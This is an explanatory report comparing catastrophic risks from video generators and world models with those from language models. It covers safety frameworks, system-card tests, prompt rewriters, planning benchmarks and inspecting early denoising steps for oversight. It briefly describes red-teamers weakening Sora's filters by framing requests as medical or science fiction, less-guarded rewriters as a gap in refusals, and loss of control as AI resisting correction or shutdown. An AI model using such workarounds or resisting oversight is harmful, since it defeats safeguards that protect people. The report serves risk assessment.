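# Catastrophic risks of video generation and world models compared with language models

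## What video generators and world models are, and what counts as a catastrophe

A video generation model produces video from text, images or other video. A world model predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. For example, it might predict where a cup will end up after a push, or what a street will look like after a left turn. Developers train language models mainly to predict text, and usually train them further to answer questions, write code and use tools. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of harm on the scale of mass casualties, major damage to critical infrastructure, or lasting loss of human control over AI. Most work on such risks from AI has focused on language models. It is much less settled whether the same worries apply to video generators and world models, partly because people use "world model" for several quite different things.

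In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads and try out actions on it before acting. AI researchers took up this idea in the 1960s, but for decades their systems worked only in narrow settings with hand-written rules. According to *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), this changed when software agents learned to practise inside an internal simulation instead of by costly trial and error in the real world, and when newer models became able to learn from images, video and sound as well as text.

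### Four systems and one cup

Picture a robot arm, a table, and a cup that someone wants moved from the left side to the right.

To train a language model, engineers first cut a large amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next (formally, it minimises −log p(next token | tokens so far), averaged over all the text). Further training on human examples and rewards turns this text predictor into a model that answers questions. It takes text, and often images, as input and produces text. Given the cup problem, it writes that the gripper should open, come down over the cup, close gently, lift, swing right and let go. That description contains no picture or motor command, though a model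 that writes code can also write a program to drive the arm, if someone has connected the model to the arm.

A diffusion video generator learns from captioned clips. Take a real clip of an arm moving a cup, compress it into a block of numbers x, and mix in random noise ε:

y = √k · x + √(1 − k) · ε

Here k ranges from 1, which leaves the clip clean, to 0, which leaves only noise. The network predicts ε from y, k and the caption, and training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and the true ε. To make a new clip, the system starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network predicts. The caption guides each of these denoising steps.

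Some video models are autoregressive instead. They predict each piece of video from the pieces before it, much as a language model predicts tokens. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with diffusion. A standard diffusion model works on the whole clip at once, so the cup's last position takes shape together with its first. Many products also use a language model to expand or rewrite the user's prompt before the video model receives it. The output is footage of an arm moving a cup. It may be beautiful, but training pushed the network towards clips that look like real ones, and the formula above includes no check on whether the cup has a plausible weight.

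An interactive world model is also trained on actions. For a robot arm, each training example includes what the camera saw, what the arm did, and what the camera saw next. The network learns to predict the next frame from the frames so far and a particular movement, which makes it action-conditioned. It might predict that a cup will slide if the gripper moves five centimetres to the right, but tip over if it moves ten. Zhang and colleagues treat this ability to compare the outcomes of different actions as the key difference from a language model. The training data is hard to get because ordinary internet video doesn't record anyone's motor commands. Researchers sometimes label such video with an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that turned one frame into the next. Small errors accumulate in long simulations because each predicted frame becomes an input to the next prediction.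 Genie 4, Google DeepMind's newest interactive world model, can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, though Google acknowledges that objects can still shift or drift, as The Indian Express reported.

A latent world model predicts compressed descriptions of a scene instead of images. An encoder turns each camera frame into a list of numbers called a latent state. A second network, the predictor, takes the latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Training compares this prediction with the encoder's output for the real next frame. If the encoder turned every frame into the same numbers, the predictions would be perfect but useless, so designers add a further requirement, such as being able to reconstruct the image from the latent state. The model can leave out details such as the grain of a table, but a person can't directly see what it predicts by looking at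 the latent states.

To move the cup, any of these systems needs a way to choose actions, and there are two common ones. A policy, the part of a system that chooses the next action from what the system observes, can turn a camera image directly into a motor command. Planning chooses a sequence of actions by comparing where different sequences would lead. To plan with a latent world model, the system encodes a photograph of the cup on the right-hand side as the goal, proposes a few hundred candidate movements, and runs each through the predictor. It picks the movement whose predicted end state is closest to the goal, carries out the first step, then looks again and repeats the process. Some systems combine a policy with planning. Think2Drive, one of the driving systems that Baraldi and colleagues review, predicts traffic in latent states and lets a planner act on the predictions. It was the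 first model to complete all 39 scenarios of a standard test in the driving simulator Carla.

Researchers define world models differently. Baraldi and colleagues include anything that takes a current observation plus some condition, such as a sentence, and predicts what comes next over a short time. Their survey therefore covers ordinary video generators and also OpenVLA, a robot controller built on a language model. Zhang and colleagues also require a representation of an environment that stays consistent over time and responds to action. This narrower definition is more useful for judging danger, because it separates models that a machine can use to predict the results of its actions from those that only make clips to watch.

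### Renderers, simulators and planners

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of the company World Labs, proposed a way to clear up the confusion in World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), and the Stanford brief, which Li co-wrote, adopts it. Li starts from a loop that textbooks on reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) have drawn for decades. An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and adjusts them to the results, takes an action that changes the state of the world (every object, position and velocity). The agent never sees that state, only observations such as the pixels from a camera, which it uses to choose its next action. Li sorts systems by which part of this loop they output.

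A renderer outputs observations, usually pixels for human eyes, such as a view of a cup from any angle. A simulator outputs the state, with geometry and physics that a program can compute on, so it can work out where the cup goes when pushed. A planner outputs actions, such as the hand movement that lifts the cup. Li classifies Google's interactive Genie 3 as a renderer because it generates what a viewer would see and has no explicit three-dimensional structure underneath. A generated drone shot of a city is also a renderer's output if the buildings look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive between them.

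The categories blur because, as Li also says, a model that really understood the cup could do all three jobs, which draw on the same knowledge. Developers have already begun to merge them in world-action models, single networks that predict future video and robot actions together. FLUX 3, which the German company Black Forest Labs launched in July 2026, trains on images, video, audio and robot actions at once. According to AI Central's *Specializing the Studio*, the company found that adding robot actions at first cut video quality by up to ten percent, but the loss disappeared after about 3,500 more training steps. A robot version sorts parts and inserts electronic units at Audi. This is still narrow factory work, but it goes a little beyond the laboratory demonstrations that made up nearly all the evidence on planners when Li wrote in June. Some systems also use language models. The *Gemini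 Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's video generator as a combination of Gemini with generative media models, and Genie 4 also relies on Gemini models.

Li goes further and argues that simulation is the central capability, because a model that masters only rendering or only planning cannot do the other jobs. There is reason for caution here, because World Labs sells tools for building simulated worlds, and the Stanford brief notes that recent world-action models seem to get their planning ability directly from learned video, without an explicit simulator. If that holds up, a good enough renderer may need little more to become a planner. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards should follow the way people use a system, because developers can easily game or outgrow capability thresholds set for one category. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability,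 defined by a developer or regulator, at which extra safeguards become mandatory.

### Which systems lead in December 2026

Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led the video ranking on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous outputs, for the week of November 9 to 15, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site. Two of its predecessors came next, then FLUX 3 and SpaceXAI's Grok Imagine Video 1.5, with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 in places six to eight. These votes measure what people like to watch and are little guide to how well a model handles physics, with which Google admits its model still struggles, as Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026) notes. Clips are still short, at 15 seconds for Google's model and 30 for Seedance 2.5. The most prominent interactive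 world models are Genie 4, which Google DeepMind announced on October 27 as a research preview, Runway's GWM Worlds 2, and Atlas from World Labs, a company that the chipmaker AMD has since agreed to buy or bought for $8.2 billion. For comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's general ranking of language models in the same November week, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the rankings for web development and for agents. OpenAI shut the app and website of Sora, the best-known video product, on April 26, 2026, and set September 24 as the end date for developers' access, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The company wanted the computing power for other things and said that Sora's researchers would keep working on world simulation for robotics, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

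### What counts as a catastrophe

The big developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds for the abilities that worry them most. The frameworks differ in detail, but five categories cover nearly all of these abilities.

Biological and chemical weapons are usually listed first. The fear is that a model could help a person with some training past a difficult step they would fail alone, by explaining the step, spotting the mistake or showing the technique. Cyberattack means finding and exploiting software flaws at a speed or scale that could bring down a power grid or a hospital network. Developers also track AI that speeds up AI research, which harms nobody directly, because it would make all the other abilities arrive sooner, possibly before safeguards are ready. Loss of control covers systems that pursue aims their operators do not share and that resist correction or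 shutdown. Large-scale manipulation means changing what very many people believe or do by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses.

The last of these is the most disputed. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the abilities it tracks as potentially catastrophic, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list. Both positions are defensible. A fake video can cause a catastrophe only indirectly, such as by helping to start a war or leading people to refuse treatment during an epidemic. But this is also the category in which video generators have the most obvious advantage over text.

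The other four fit video and world models awkwardly because developers wrote them for systems that can explain a synthesis or write an exploit, and a network that only turns noise into footage can do neither. None of the five clearly covers machines that move. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model able to steer aid through a disaster zone can also steer a weapon through it, and that an error in a simulated world passes unnoticed to every system trained in it. Such a weapon, or a fault that makes a whole fleet of vehicles fail at once on an icy morning, could cause harm on a catastrophic scale even if the model had no bad intent.

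Physical risk is not unique to world models. Language models now run code and operate tools as agents, and one that breaks into a water utility's control system can do physical damage too. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge*, Russell Wald, HAI's executive director, argues that language models mainly pose information risks, such as misinformation and bias, while world models pose physical ones because their errors can injure people. He is right about world models, but his description of language models is a few years out of date, and the brief concedes that any AI acting without a human decision-maker raises the same question.

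Scale also separates catastrophes from harms that video generators already cause every day, including fraud by faked video call, the copying of artists' work and the harassment of private people. The clearest case is non-consensual sexual imagery, which has real victims now, whereas no one has been harmed by a bioweapon made with the help of a video model. But each case injures one person or a small group, and even many cases together do not amount to mass casualties or a loss of control over AI. A single delivery robot running into a pedestrian is not a catastrophe for the same reason. The remedies differ too, since filters, takedown rules and criminal law do a lot against fake nude images but very little against a system that helps someone grow a pathogen.

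For any particular system, then, the question is whether it could cause or contribute to harm on the catastrophic scale, and whether the danger differs from that of the language models people can already use. The comparison is needed because a video that shows a laboratory technique adds little if a chatbot explains it equally well, and adds a good deal if the hard part is something a person has to see. Answering takes eight checks:

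1. What dangerous knowledge does the system hold, and does it sit in the video network or in a language model attached to it?
2. Does the system plan, and can anyone inspect the plan before it takes effect?
3. Does anything give it a goal, or does it only predict?
4. By what route do its predictions become physical actions, and where could a person stop them?
5. What do developers train or test inside it, and what happens to those systems if the simulated world is wrong?
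6. What does its footage do to the people who see it, including people who stop believing real footage?
7. Which laws and company rules apply to it?
8. Does work on such systems make AI as a whole more dangerous, even where the system itself is harmless?

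## Find what dangerous knowledge the system holds, and in which part

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a system card or model card that describes the safety tests it ran. For a video generator, this card is the natural place to start, because the company can test the model without its filters and outsiders usually can't. But companies test very different things on different models, so a 99% score in one card may have nothing to do with the danger another card covers.

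### What the developers tested

OpenAI's clearest judgment on catastrophic risk from video models is two years old. The *Sora System Card* (2024) assesses Sora against the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own set of capability thresholds. OpenAI had no evidence that Sora posed a significant risk in hacking, in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or in acting autonomously. It saw a possible risk only in persuasion, which concerns the effect of footage on viewers. It explained briefly that the other risks come from models that interact with computers, scientific knowledge or autonomous decision-making, all of which it considered beyond a video tool's scope for the time being.

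That argument rests on the product's intended use, and OpenAI gave no test score to support it. In the testing it did describe, people in nine countries spent the last months of 2024 trying to make Sora produce forbidden footage, using more than 15,000 generations. They found, for instance, that framing a request as a medical scene or science fiction weakened the filters against sexual material until OpenAI added new ones.

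Most of the argument is sound. Sora returned only video, so it couldn't log in to a server or run a program. The part about scientific knowledge is weaker because it depends on what else the product contains, and Sora already had a step that transformed users' prompts.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) drops this argument and does not mention the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI collected thousands of prompts designed to produce harmful footage, ran them through a version of the model that would not refuse, and measured how much of the output its filters caught. The filters caught 95.10% of violent and gory material and 99.70% of self-harm material, with the other categories in between. They also let through between 94.60% and 99.11% of harmless clips, depending on the category. The filters did well, but the tests did not measure whether anything inside Sora 2 could help a person culture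 a pathogen.

Google's first model card for Gemini Omni Flash, from May 2026, also reports no results against the company's own capability thresholds. Google DeepMind described tests for deliberate misuse and for failures in ordinary use, and held back a feature that changes what people in a video say until it understood the risks better. The card links to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers weapons, hacking, AI research and harmful manipulation, but that report is about Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier language model.

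Google updated its May card for Omni Flash on August 27 and issued a card for Omni 1.2 Flash on November 5, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index. An assessor should look for threshold results in those two cards. The index has no card for any Genie model. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, describes "rigorous safety evaluations" against harmful or malicious content but gives no threshold results.

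Google's own rules could allow this. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses a new frontier model against its thresholds before the first release outside the company. For later versions, it decides whether a new assessment is necessary, based partly on the model's modality (whether it handles text, video and so on). It can also skip the assessment for a low-risk release to a small group of trusted testers. That exemption could have covered Genie 4 in October, but on November 18 Google opened the model to AI Ultra subscribers, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026). Google also decides whether Genie 4 counts as a "frontier model", and the Genie page doesn't make clear what it decided.

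OpenAI handled its language models differently. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), it treated all three models in the family (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. For biology, High means that a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. The next level, Critical, means that it can help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or can run the whole engineering process without people.

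Four tests went into the High decision in biology. OpenAI set the pass mark for each from the scores of human experts.

| Test | What the model had to do | Expert mark | Best GPT-5.6 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Pick every true statement about a laboratory problem, and no false one | 31% | 55.5% |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions | Explain how to repair a published procedure that contains an error | 54% | 43.5% |
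| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | Answer multiple-choice questions that are obscure to anyone outside the field or without hands-on experience | 80% | 84.1%, counting refusals as correct |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | Find the mistake in unpublished procedures that scientists had used themselves | 36.4% | 48.0% |

The models passed three of four tests, though OpenAI thinks two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative. It calls the High rating precautionary. The models fell short on three further tests for the Critical level, all on designing proteins or DNA, two of them by a wide margin. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk, separately tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the biology filters off. It concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including skilled laboratory workers with little computing experience, but had important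 weaknesses in judgment.

In cybersecurity, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.7% of a set of hacking puzzles that OpenAI had picked because an earlier model usually failed them, but it could not produce a working critical-severity attack on widely used, well-defended software. Eight weeks later, on September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra is therefore the language model to compare with a video generator on hacking.

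### Why text and code carry most of the danger

Video models look safe partly because nobody has run the hard tests on them, but there are also decent reasons to expect a network that only generates video to score poorly on those tests.

Hacking suits a language model better than a video model because an attack on software is itself text, which a computer can run as it stands. For its hacking puzzles, OpenAI gave the model a Linux machine with the usual hacking tools, so it could write a command, run it, read the error message and try again. A video model can't work this way because footage of a terminal window contains no program, and someone would have to copy the code off the screen by hand. The copy would probably be wrong, since Google lists accurate text among the weaknesses of Gemini Omni Flash, and Genie 4 often renders legible words only if they were in the user's opening description.

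Biology is similar, though less clear-cut. Much of what a would-be weapon maker needs is exact information, such as a quantity, a temperature, the order of the steps or a DNA sequence. Text conveys this easily, but a clip of someone using a pipette mostly shows one clear liquid going into another, and the viewer can't tell what the liquids are, how much of each there is or how cold they are.

Beginners' experiments usually fail, and OpenAI suspects that learning bench work, especially troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for novices. Help with troubleshooting takes a conversation, which footage made in advance can't provide. The novice describes a cloudy flask or a missing band, the model suggests a cause, and the novice comes back the next day with a new problem.

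All of this is about a network that only makes footage, though, and few of the leading products consist of one.

### Taking a product apart

Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) ran the best experiment on this point in *Thinking with Video*, testing Sora 2 on school and university exam questions. They gave it each question as both a text prompt and an image, and asked for a video of someone writing out the solution, with the final answer spoken aloud. A language model then marked the last frame and the speech separately.

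Sora 2's spoken answers were right on 98.9% of grade-school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark) and 92.0% of a set of competition problems (MATH-500). On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 57.6%, compared with 83% to 86% for three leading language models of the time. These scores alone are not enough to conclude that video generators have learned science.

Tong and colleagues suspected that Sora 2's video generator was not solving mathematics problems itself. They first ruled out memorised answers by changing the numbers in the problems, and Sora 2 did about as well on the new versions. They then checked the on-screen working for 115 questions that it had answered correctly in both picture and sound. Only 13.91% of the written solutions were fully correct, and 43.48% were unreadable or illogical. This suggests that the correct answers came from another part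 of the system.

Sora 2's prompt rewriter, the language model that processes a request before the video network does, probably solved the problems. Nobody outside OpenAI could switch it off, so the researchers tested Wan 2.5, a video model whose rewriter can be switched off. With the rewriter off, Wan's last frame had the right answer to 0% of the GSM8K questions, 0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 2.0% on MMMU, a test whose questions include images. With the rewriter on, the scores were 78.4%, 74.1% and 47.0%. Wan's rewriter had solved the problems and passed the steps to the video network to draw.

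MMLU questions offer four options, so blind guessing should score about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the bare network mostly failed to put any answer on the screen. This result shows that the network produced no usable knowledge of the subjects, which is what matters in practice, but it doesn't show that the network has none. For Sora 2 itself, the rewriter explanation remains an inference, though a good one.

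The result undercuts part of OpenAI's 2024 argument. Scientific knowledge may have been beyond Sora's scope as a video tool, but it was within Sora 2's, very probably because of the language model attached to it. But a chatbot of the same quality can usually work out whatever a rewriter can, and it gives the answer in clean text that the user can ask follow-up questions about. The extra danger comes mainly from weaker filtering. A company may train its chatbot carefully to refuse questions about pathogens, then use a less guarded language model as the rewriter in a video app, behind filters that look mostly for nudity and gore. OpenAI rightly scanned captions and speech as well as pictures in Sora 2.

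Where the rewriter can be switched off, an assessor can repeat the Wan experiment with laboratory or hacking questions instead of school mathematics. The assessor would put the same questions to the language model alone, to the video network with the rewriter off, and to the whole product. If the product does no better than its language model, the danger comes from the language model, and any existing assessment of that model is the relevant one. If the product does better, the combination has added capability and needs its own assessment.

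Genie 4 has other parts besides a rewriter and a video network. Google uses Gemini Omni to ground the simulation in how the real world looks and behaves, while other Gemini models do the reasoning that keeps events coherent. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) describes one set-up in which Gemini 3.8 Flash acts as a guide. It watches the scene, breaks a goal into steps, checks whether each step has worked, and revises the plan if the user interferes. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation runs. In Google's demonstration, a simulated version of Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo played checkers.

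The product as a whole therefore inherits a language model's knowledge, and some of that knowledge passes through text that people can read. If Argon planned a dangerous laboratory procedure, the plan would appear in captions before any pictures were made, and a filter could catch it there. The safety assessment also seems to be done part by part. The frontier safety section of the guide's model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, relies on Google's evaluation of the earlier Gemini 3.7 Flash, which is reasonable if the newer model is only slightly better. This approach doesn't cover what happens when the guide directs a simulator, although Google's framework does aim to test models together with the extra tools that people are likely to build around them.

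Gemini Omni has fewer separable parts. Google Cloud's developer documentation, *Gemini Omni Flash Preview*, describes a single model that returns both video and text and can take in more than 130,000 tokens at once. Even if an assessor could switch off every helper around it, the network that generates the video would still be able to handle language. It is unclear how much of Gemini's scientific ability remains, because training one network for both language and video may have reduced it.

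All four of OpenAI's biology tests for the High level consist of questions with written answers. Omni can also answer questions in writing, so Google could run the same kind of test on it in an afternoon. If Omni scored far below the Gemini language models, publishing that result would settle most of the worry about this part of the risk.

### Whether footage can teach the hands

So far the footage itself has appeared harmless. The best reason to doubt this is that video could teach tacit knowledge, the skill that experienced people have but struggle to write down, such as how hard to press or what a healthy culture looks like. People learn it largely by watching someone who already has it. OpenAI names the need for tacit knowledge as one of the main barriers to a novice making a biological weapon. If that is right, a generator that could show any technique on request, slowly and from any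 angle, would help novices most where text helps them least.

Language models already have some of this practical knowledge. Two of the four tests in the table were written to capture hands-on experience, and GPT-5.6 beat the expert mark on both. Some of the virology questions came with images, so a current language model can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. But these tests only measure how well a model answers questions. A novice might get excellent advice from a model and still make mistakes in the lab, and OpenAI says that studies of people working in real laboratories could still change its conclusion. To add to what language models offer, video would have to help novices carry out the work competently.

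Whether generated video could teach a technique depends on its accuracy, and the outlook for that is poor. The details that make a technique work are often small or invisible, such as an angle, a pause or a slight pressure. A clip that gets them wrong can look just as convincing, and training rewards convincing clips. Google also admits to trouble with physics. A showcase scene on its Genie 4 page has a robot arm dispensing liquid into a laboratory plate and setting off tiny electric sparks. The prompt asked for the sparks, so they aren't an error, but the scene shows how readily such a system will render a laboratory procedure that has nothing to do with how laboratories work.

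Sora 2's written solutions to mathematics problems support the same conclusion. The videos worked through each problem step by step, and all of them ended on the right answer, but the great majority contained faulty steps that would have misled anyone who copied them. A careful reader can spot a bad line of mathematics, but a beginner watching a physical demonstration can't tell that a hand is at the wrong angle. This comparison is an analogy, since drawing legible symbols and showing a plausible hand are different skills, and a generator may well be better at hands.

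Laboratories have already filmed ordinary techniques for training and teaching, so a student can watch a real person perform a standard method. A video generator would add the most for rare and dangerous procedures that have no public footage, but those are presumably the least represented in its training data. It could perhaps piece them together from related techniques. I expect it would get the critical details wrong, but that is a guess, and these systems are improving quickly.

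A randomized trial could test whether generated video teaches beginners more than a language model alone does. Researchers would pick a harmless technique that beginners find hard and randomly assign them to learn it with a good language model, the same model plus generated clips, or the same model plus real footage. Judges who didn't know who was in which group would then count how many people in each could do the task. If the generated clips raised the success rate over the language model alone, they would contain real knowledge. If real footage worked as well or better, the generator would matter only for techniques that have no real footage. Companies already run similar studies of how much language models help novices in the laboratory, so adding a video group would be a small change.

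Systems that combine conversation with video generation deserve the closest attention. Omni accepts video as well as producing it, and users can already revise a clip by talking to the model. If a later version could analyze footage of a beginner's failed attempt, identify what went wrong, and generate a corrected clip of the same hands at the same bench, it would combine the conversation that makes language models useful with the demonstration that makes video useful. The objection that footage can't troubleshoot would then no longer apply. Today the clips last only seconds and their physics is unreliable, but neither limit looks permanent.

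### A checklist for the parts

An assessor outside the company may not be able to do all the checks below. Where a check is impossible, it is sensible to assume that the product has the abilities of the best language model inside it.

| Part | What to find out | The mistake this prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video network on its own | What it can answer with every helper switched off | Crediting the network with answers that a language model supplied |
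| Prompt rewriter | Which language model it is, and whether it refuses what the company's chatbot refuses | Clearing a product as "only video" when a capable language model sits in front of it |
| Guide or planner, as in Genie 4 | Which version the company assessed against its thresholds, and whether it tested the guide together with the simulator | Taking an assessment of one part, or of an older version, as an assessment of the whole |
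| Merged network, as in Omni | Its scores on the same written biology and hacking questions that language models get | Assuming that a model which outputs video holds no science |
| Tools | Whether any part can run code, browse the web or operate a machine | Treating a system that can only describe an attack like one that can carry it out |
| Uploads | Whether users can submit footage of their own work and get corrections | Overlooking troubleshooting, the kind of help that novices most need |
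| Filters | Whether they cover on-screen text, captions and speech, and look for weapons and hacking as well as nudity and gore | Reading a 99% score on self-harm footage as evidence about pathogens |
| Point of comparison | How the whole product does against the strongest language model that the same user could get | Counting as new a danger that a chatbot already poses, or missing one because the comparison is a year old |

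## Test whether the model plans, and whether the plan can be seen

If a model can plan, someone who wants to cause harm only has to give it a goal, rather than work out every step. Planning means comparing where different actions would lead, so a clip that shows a sensible sequence doesn't prove that the model planned it. For example, a video generator can show someone changing a light bulb because it trained on footage of people doing it. Researchers therefore tend to test planning with mazes and puzzles, where the layout is new and a program can check every move.

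### The claim that Veo 3 solves mazes

The claim that video models can reason gained wide attention in September 2025 with *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper reporting tests of Veo 3, then Google's newest video generator. The researchers gave the model a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, then judged the eight-second clip it generated. Nobody had trained Veo 3 for these tasks. In the maze test, a red circle had to slide along a white path to a green circle, and a program checked that it crossed no walls. On 5×5 mazes, Veo 3 produced at least one correct clip within ten tries 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, the previous version.

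Veo 3 was also much better than Veo 2 at completing half-drawn symmetrical patterns. On visual analogies (A is to B as C is to what?), it handled changes of colour and size but did worse than random guessing on reflections and rotations. The researchers suggested that the model works through a problem frame by frame, much as a language model works through one in written steps, and called this a "chain of frames".

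Ten tries is a generous allowance, because a model that solves each maze only one time in seven will still succeed at least once about 79% of the time if the tries are independent. The extra tries help someone who can check the clips and discard the failures, but not a robot that acts on the first clip.

Like Sora 2, Veo 3 has a prompt rewriter, the component that very probably answered Sora 2's exam questions. Wiedemer and colleagues treated the rewriter and the video network as a single black box, and thought the rewriter had probably solved their Sudoku puzzles. For mazes and symmetry, they checked that Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably find the answer from the picture alone, which is decent evidence that the video network found the routes. Video may not be essential, however. A Google image generator, which makes only a single picture, matched or beat Veo 3 on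 rectangular mazes but failed on every irregular one.

### Scores on broader tests

Other groups soon built broader tests. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced MME-CoF, a set of 59 tasks in 12 categories, from tracing a path to reading a chart. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Gen-ViRe, a set of 72 tasks. Both used a language model as the judge. *MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) was stricter and gave a clip credit only if it met every requirement of the task, so a maze solution failed if the circle touched a wall or the maze changed shape. The newest of these tests, *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, August 2026), multiplied a score for progress towards the goal by a score for keeping to the rules.

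| Test | Scale | Best video model | Google's Veo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MME-CoF, by Guo and colleagues | 0 to 4 | Sora 2: 1.72 | Veo 3: 1.45 |
| Gen-ViRe, by Liu and colleagues | 0 to 1 | Sora 2: 0.560 | Veo 3.1: 0.486 |
| MMGR mazes, by Cai and colleagues | Share solved | Veo 3: 3.67% | Veo 3: 3.67% |
| VGI-Bench, by He and colleagues | 0 to 100 | Seedance 2.0: 51.0 | Veo 3.1: 32.0 |

Veo 3's maze score of 3.67% is far below 78%, probably partly because the mazes differed and partly because of the ten-try rule. Cai and colleagues also gave their mazes to Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, which solved 59.33% of them in text. On Sudoku, all three video models scored zero, while Gemini 3 Pro scored about 64%.

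A video model can score well on Gen-ViRe's planning tasks by reproducing a familiar sequence instead of planning. The tasks included choosing the right tool, changing a light bulb and clicking through a computer menu, and plenty of footage shows people doing such things. This may explain why Hailuo 2.3 scored 0.778 on planning, and why every leading model did better on planning than on abstract patterns or logic. When Guo and colleagues asked Veo 3 to follow unfamiliar routes, it sometimes managed short, simple ones but almost always failed on long ones with many branches.

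Newer models do better, but the progress is uneven. The 51.0 for ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 is a score on tasks near the edge of what these models can do, because He and colleagues kept a type of task only if at least one leading model had solved a sample and at least one had failed. They also used realistic pictures, since video models often fail on line drawings, which suggests that the earlier maze scores were somewhat too low. Seedance 2.5, the successor to 2.0, still makes basic errors. In an example from *ViDecide* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, November 2026), it reached the target arrangement of a puzzle by making physically impossible moves.

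### Reading a route out of an unfinished video

Most of these tests judge only the finished clip. When the route takes shape also matters for safety, since an overseer might be able to see it and stop the process before anything acts on it. In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (Princeton, March 2026) tested this on over 480 mazes with two publicly downloadable video models, Alibaba's Wan2.2 and Tencent's HunyuanVideo-1.5. In the main set, an elf had to cross a grid to reach a gift without stepping on patches of frozen lake.

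Both models use flow matching, a close relative of training a network to predict noise. Take a clean clip x, stored as a block of numbers, and random noise ε. At noise level t, which runs from 0 to 1, the network sees the mixture

y = (1 − t) · x + t · ε

At t = 0 this is the clean clip, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. As t rises, the mixture moves in a straight line from x to ε, with constant velocity

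v = ε − x

The network learns to predict the velocity v from y, t, the first frame and the prompt. To make a new clip, the system follows the predicted velocity from t = 1 back to t = 0 in small denoising steps. Wan2.2 takes 40 steps.

The straight line makes it possible to estimate the end of the process from any point along it:

estimated clean video = y − t · v

This is the current state minus the noise level times the predicted velocity. Substituting the definitions gives (1 − t) · x + t · ε − t · (ε − x) = x, so a perfect prediction of v would give the finished clip at any step. Real predictions are imperfect, so the early estimate is blurry and sharpens as t falls. Anyone can watch it once the system has decoded it into frames.

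To measure how closely an early estimate matches the finished route, Newman and colleagues laid the maze's grid over the video. They counted the pixels in each cell that differed from the background, summed over all frames, so the cells along the elf's path had high counts. They then compared the early counts with the final ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the motion falls in the same cells in the same proportions and 0 when there is no overlap.

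Suppose a maze has four cells and the final counts are 10, 10, 10 and 0, while the early estimate is 10, 10, 4 and 3. The cosine similarity is 240 / (17.3 × 15), or about 0.92. This is high, even though the early estimate shows faint movement in the fourth cell, which the elf never visits in the finished clip.

On Wan2.2, the similarity averaged 93% by step 5 of 40 and was almost perfect by step 10. The 93% is the average similarity over 163 mazes of the smallest size, 4×4, not the share of mazes in which the route was already fixed. Newman and colleagues saw the same early rise at every maze size and in both models, but it came somewhat later on larger mazes, where it was better to check at step 10 or 15.

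To test whether the later steps could change the route, they also mixed noise back into a half-finished video and let the model finish it again. By the same measure, the new route differed from the old one by at most 25%, while clips that started from different random noise differed by 68%. The starting noise seems to determine most of the route.

This makes it cheap to search for a good route. With a budget of 400 runs of the network, ordinary sampling can finish ten clips at 40 runs each. The Princeton method takes every candidate through only five steps, scores the blurry estimates and finishes the best one. Setting aside 40 runs for the clip it will finish leaves 360, enough for 72 more candidates at five runs each, so it screens 73 routes instead of 10:

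(400 − 40) / 5 + 1 = 73

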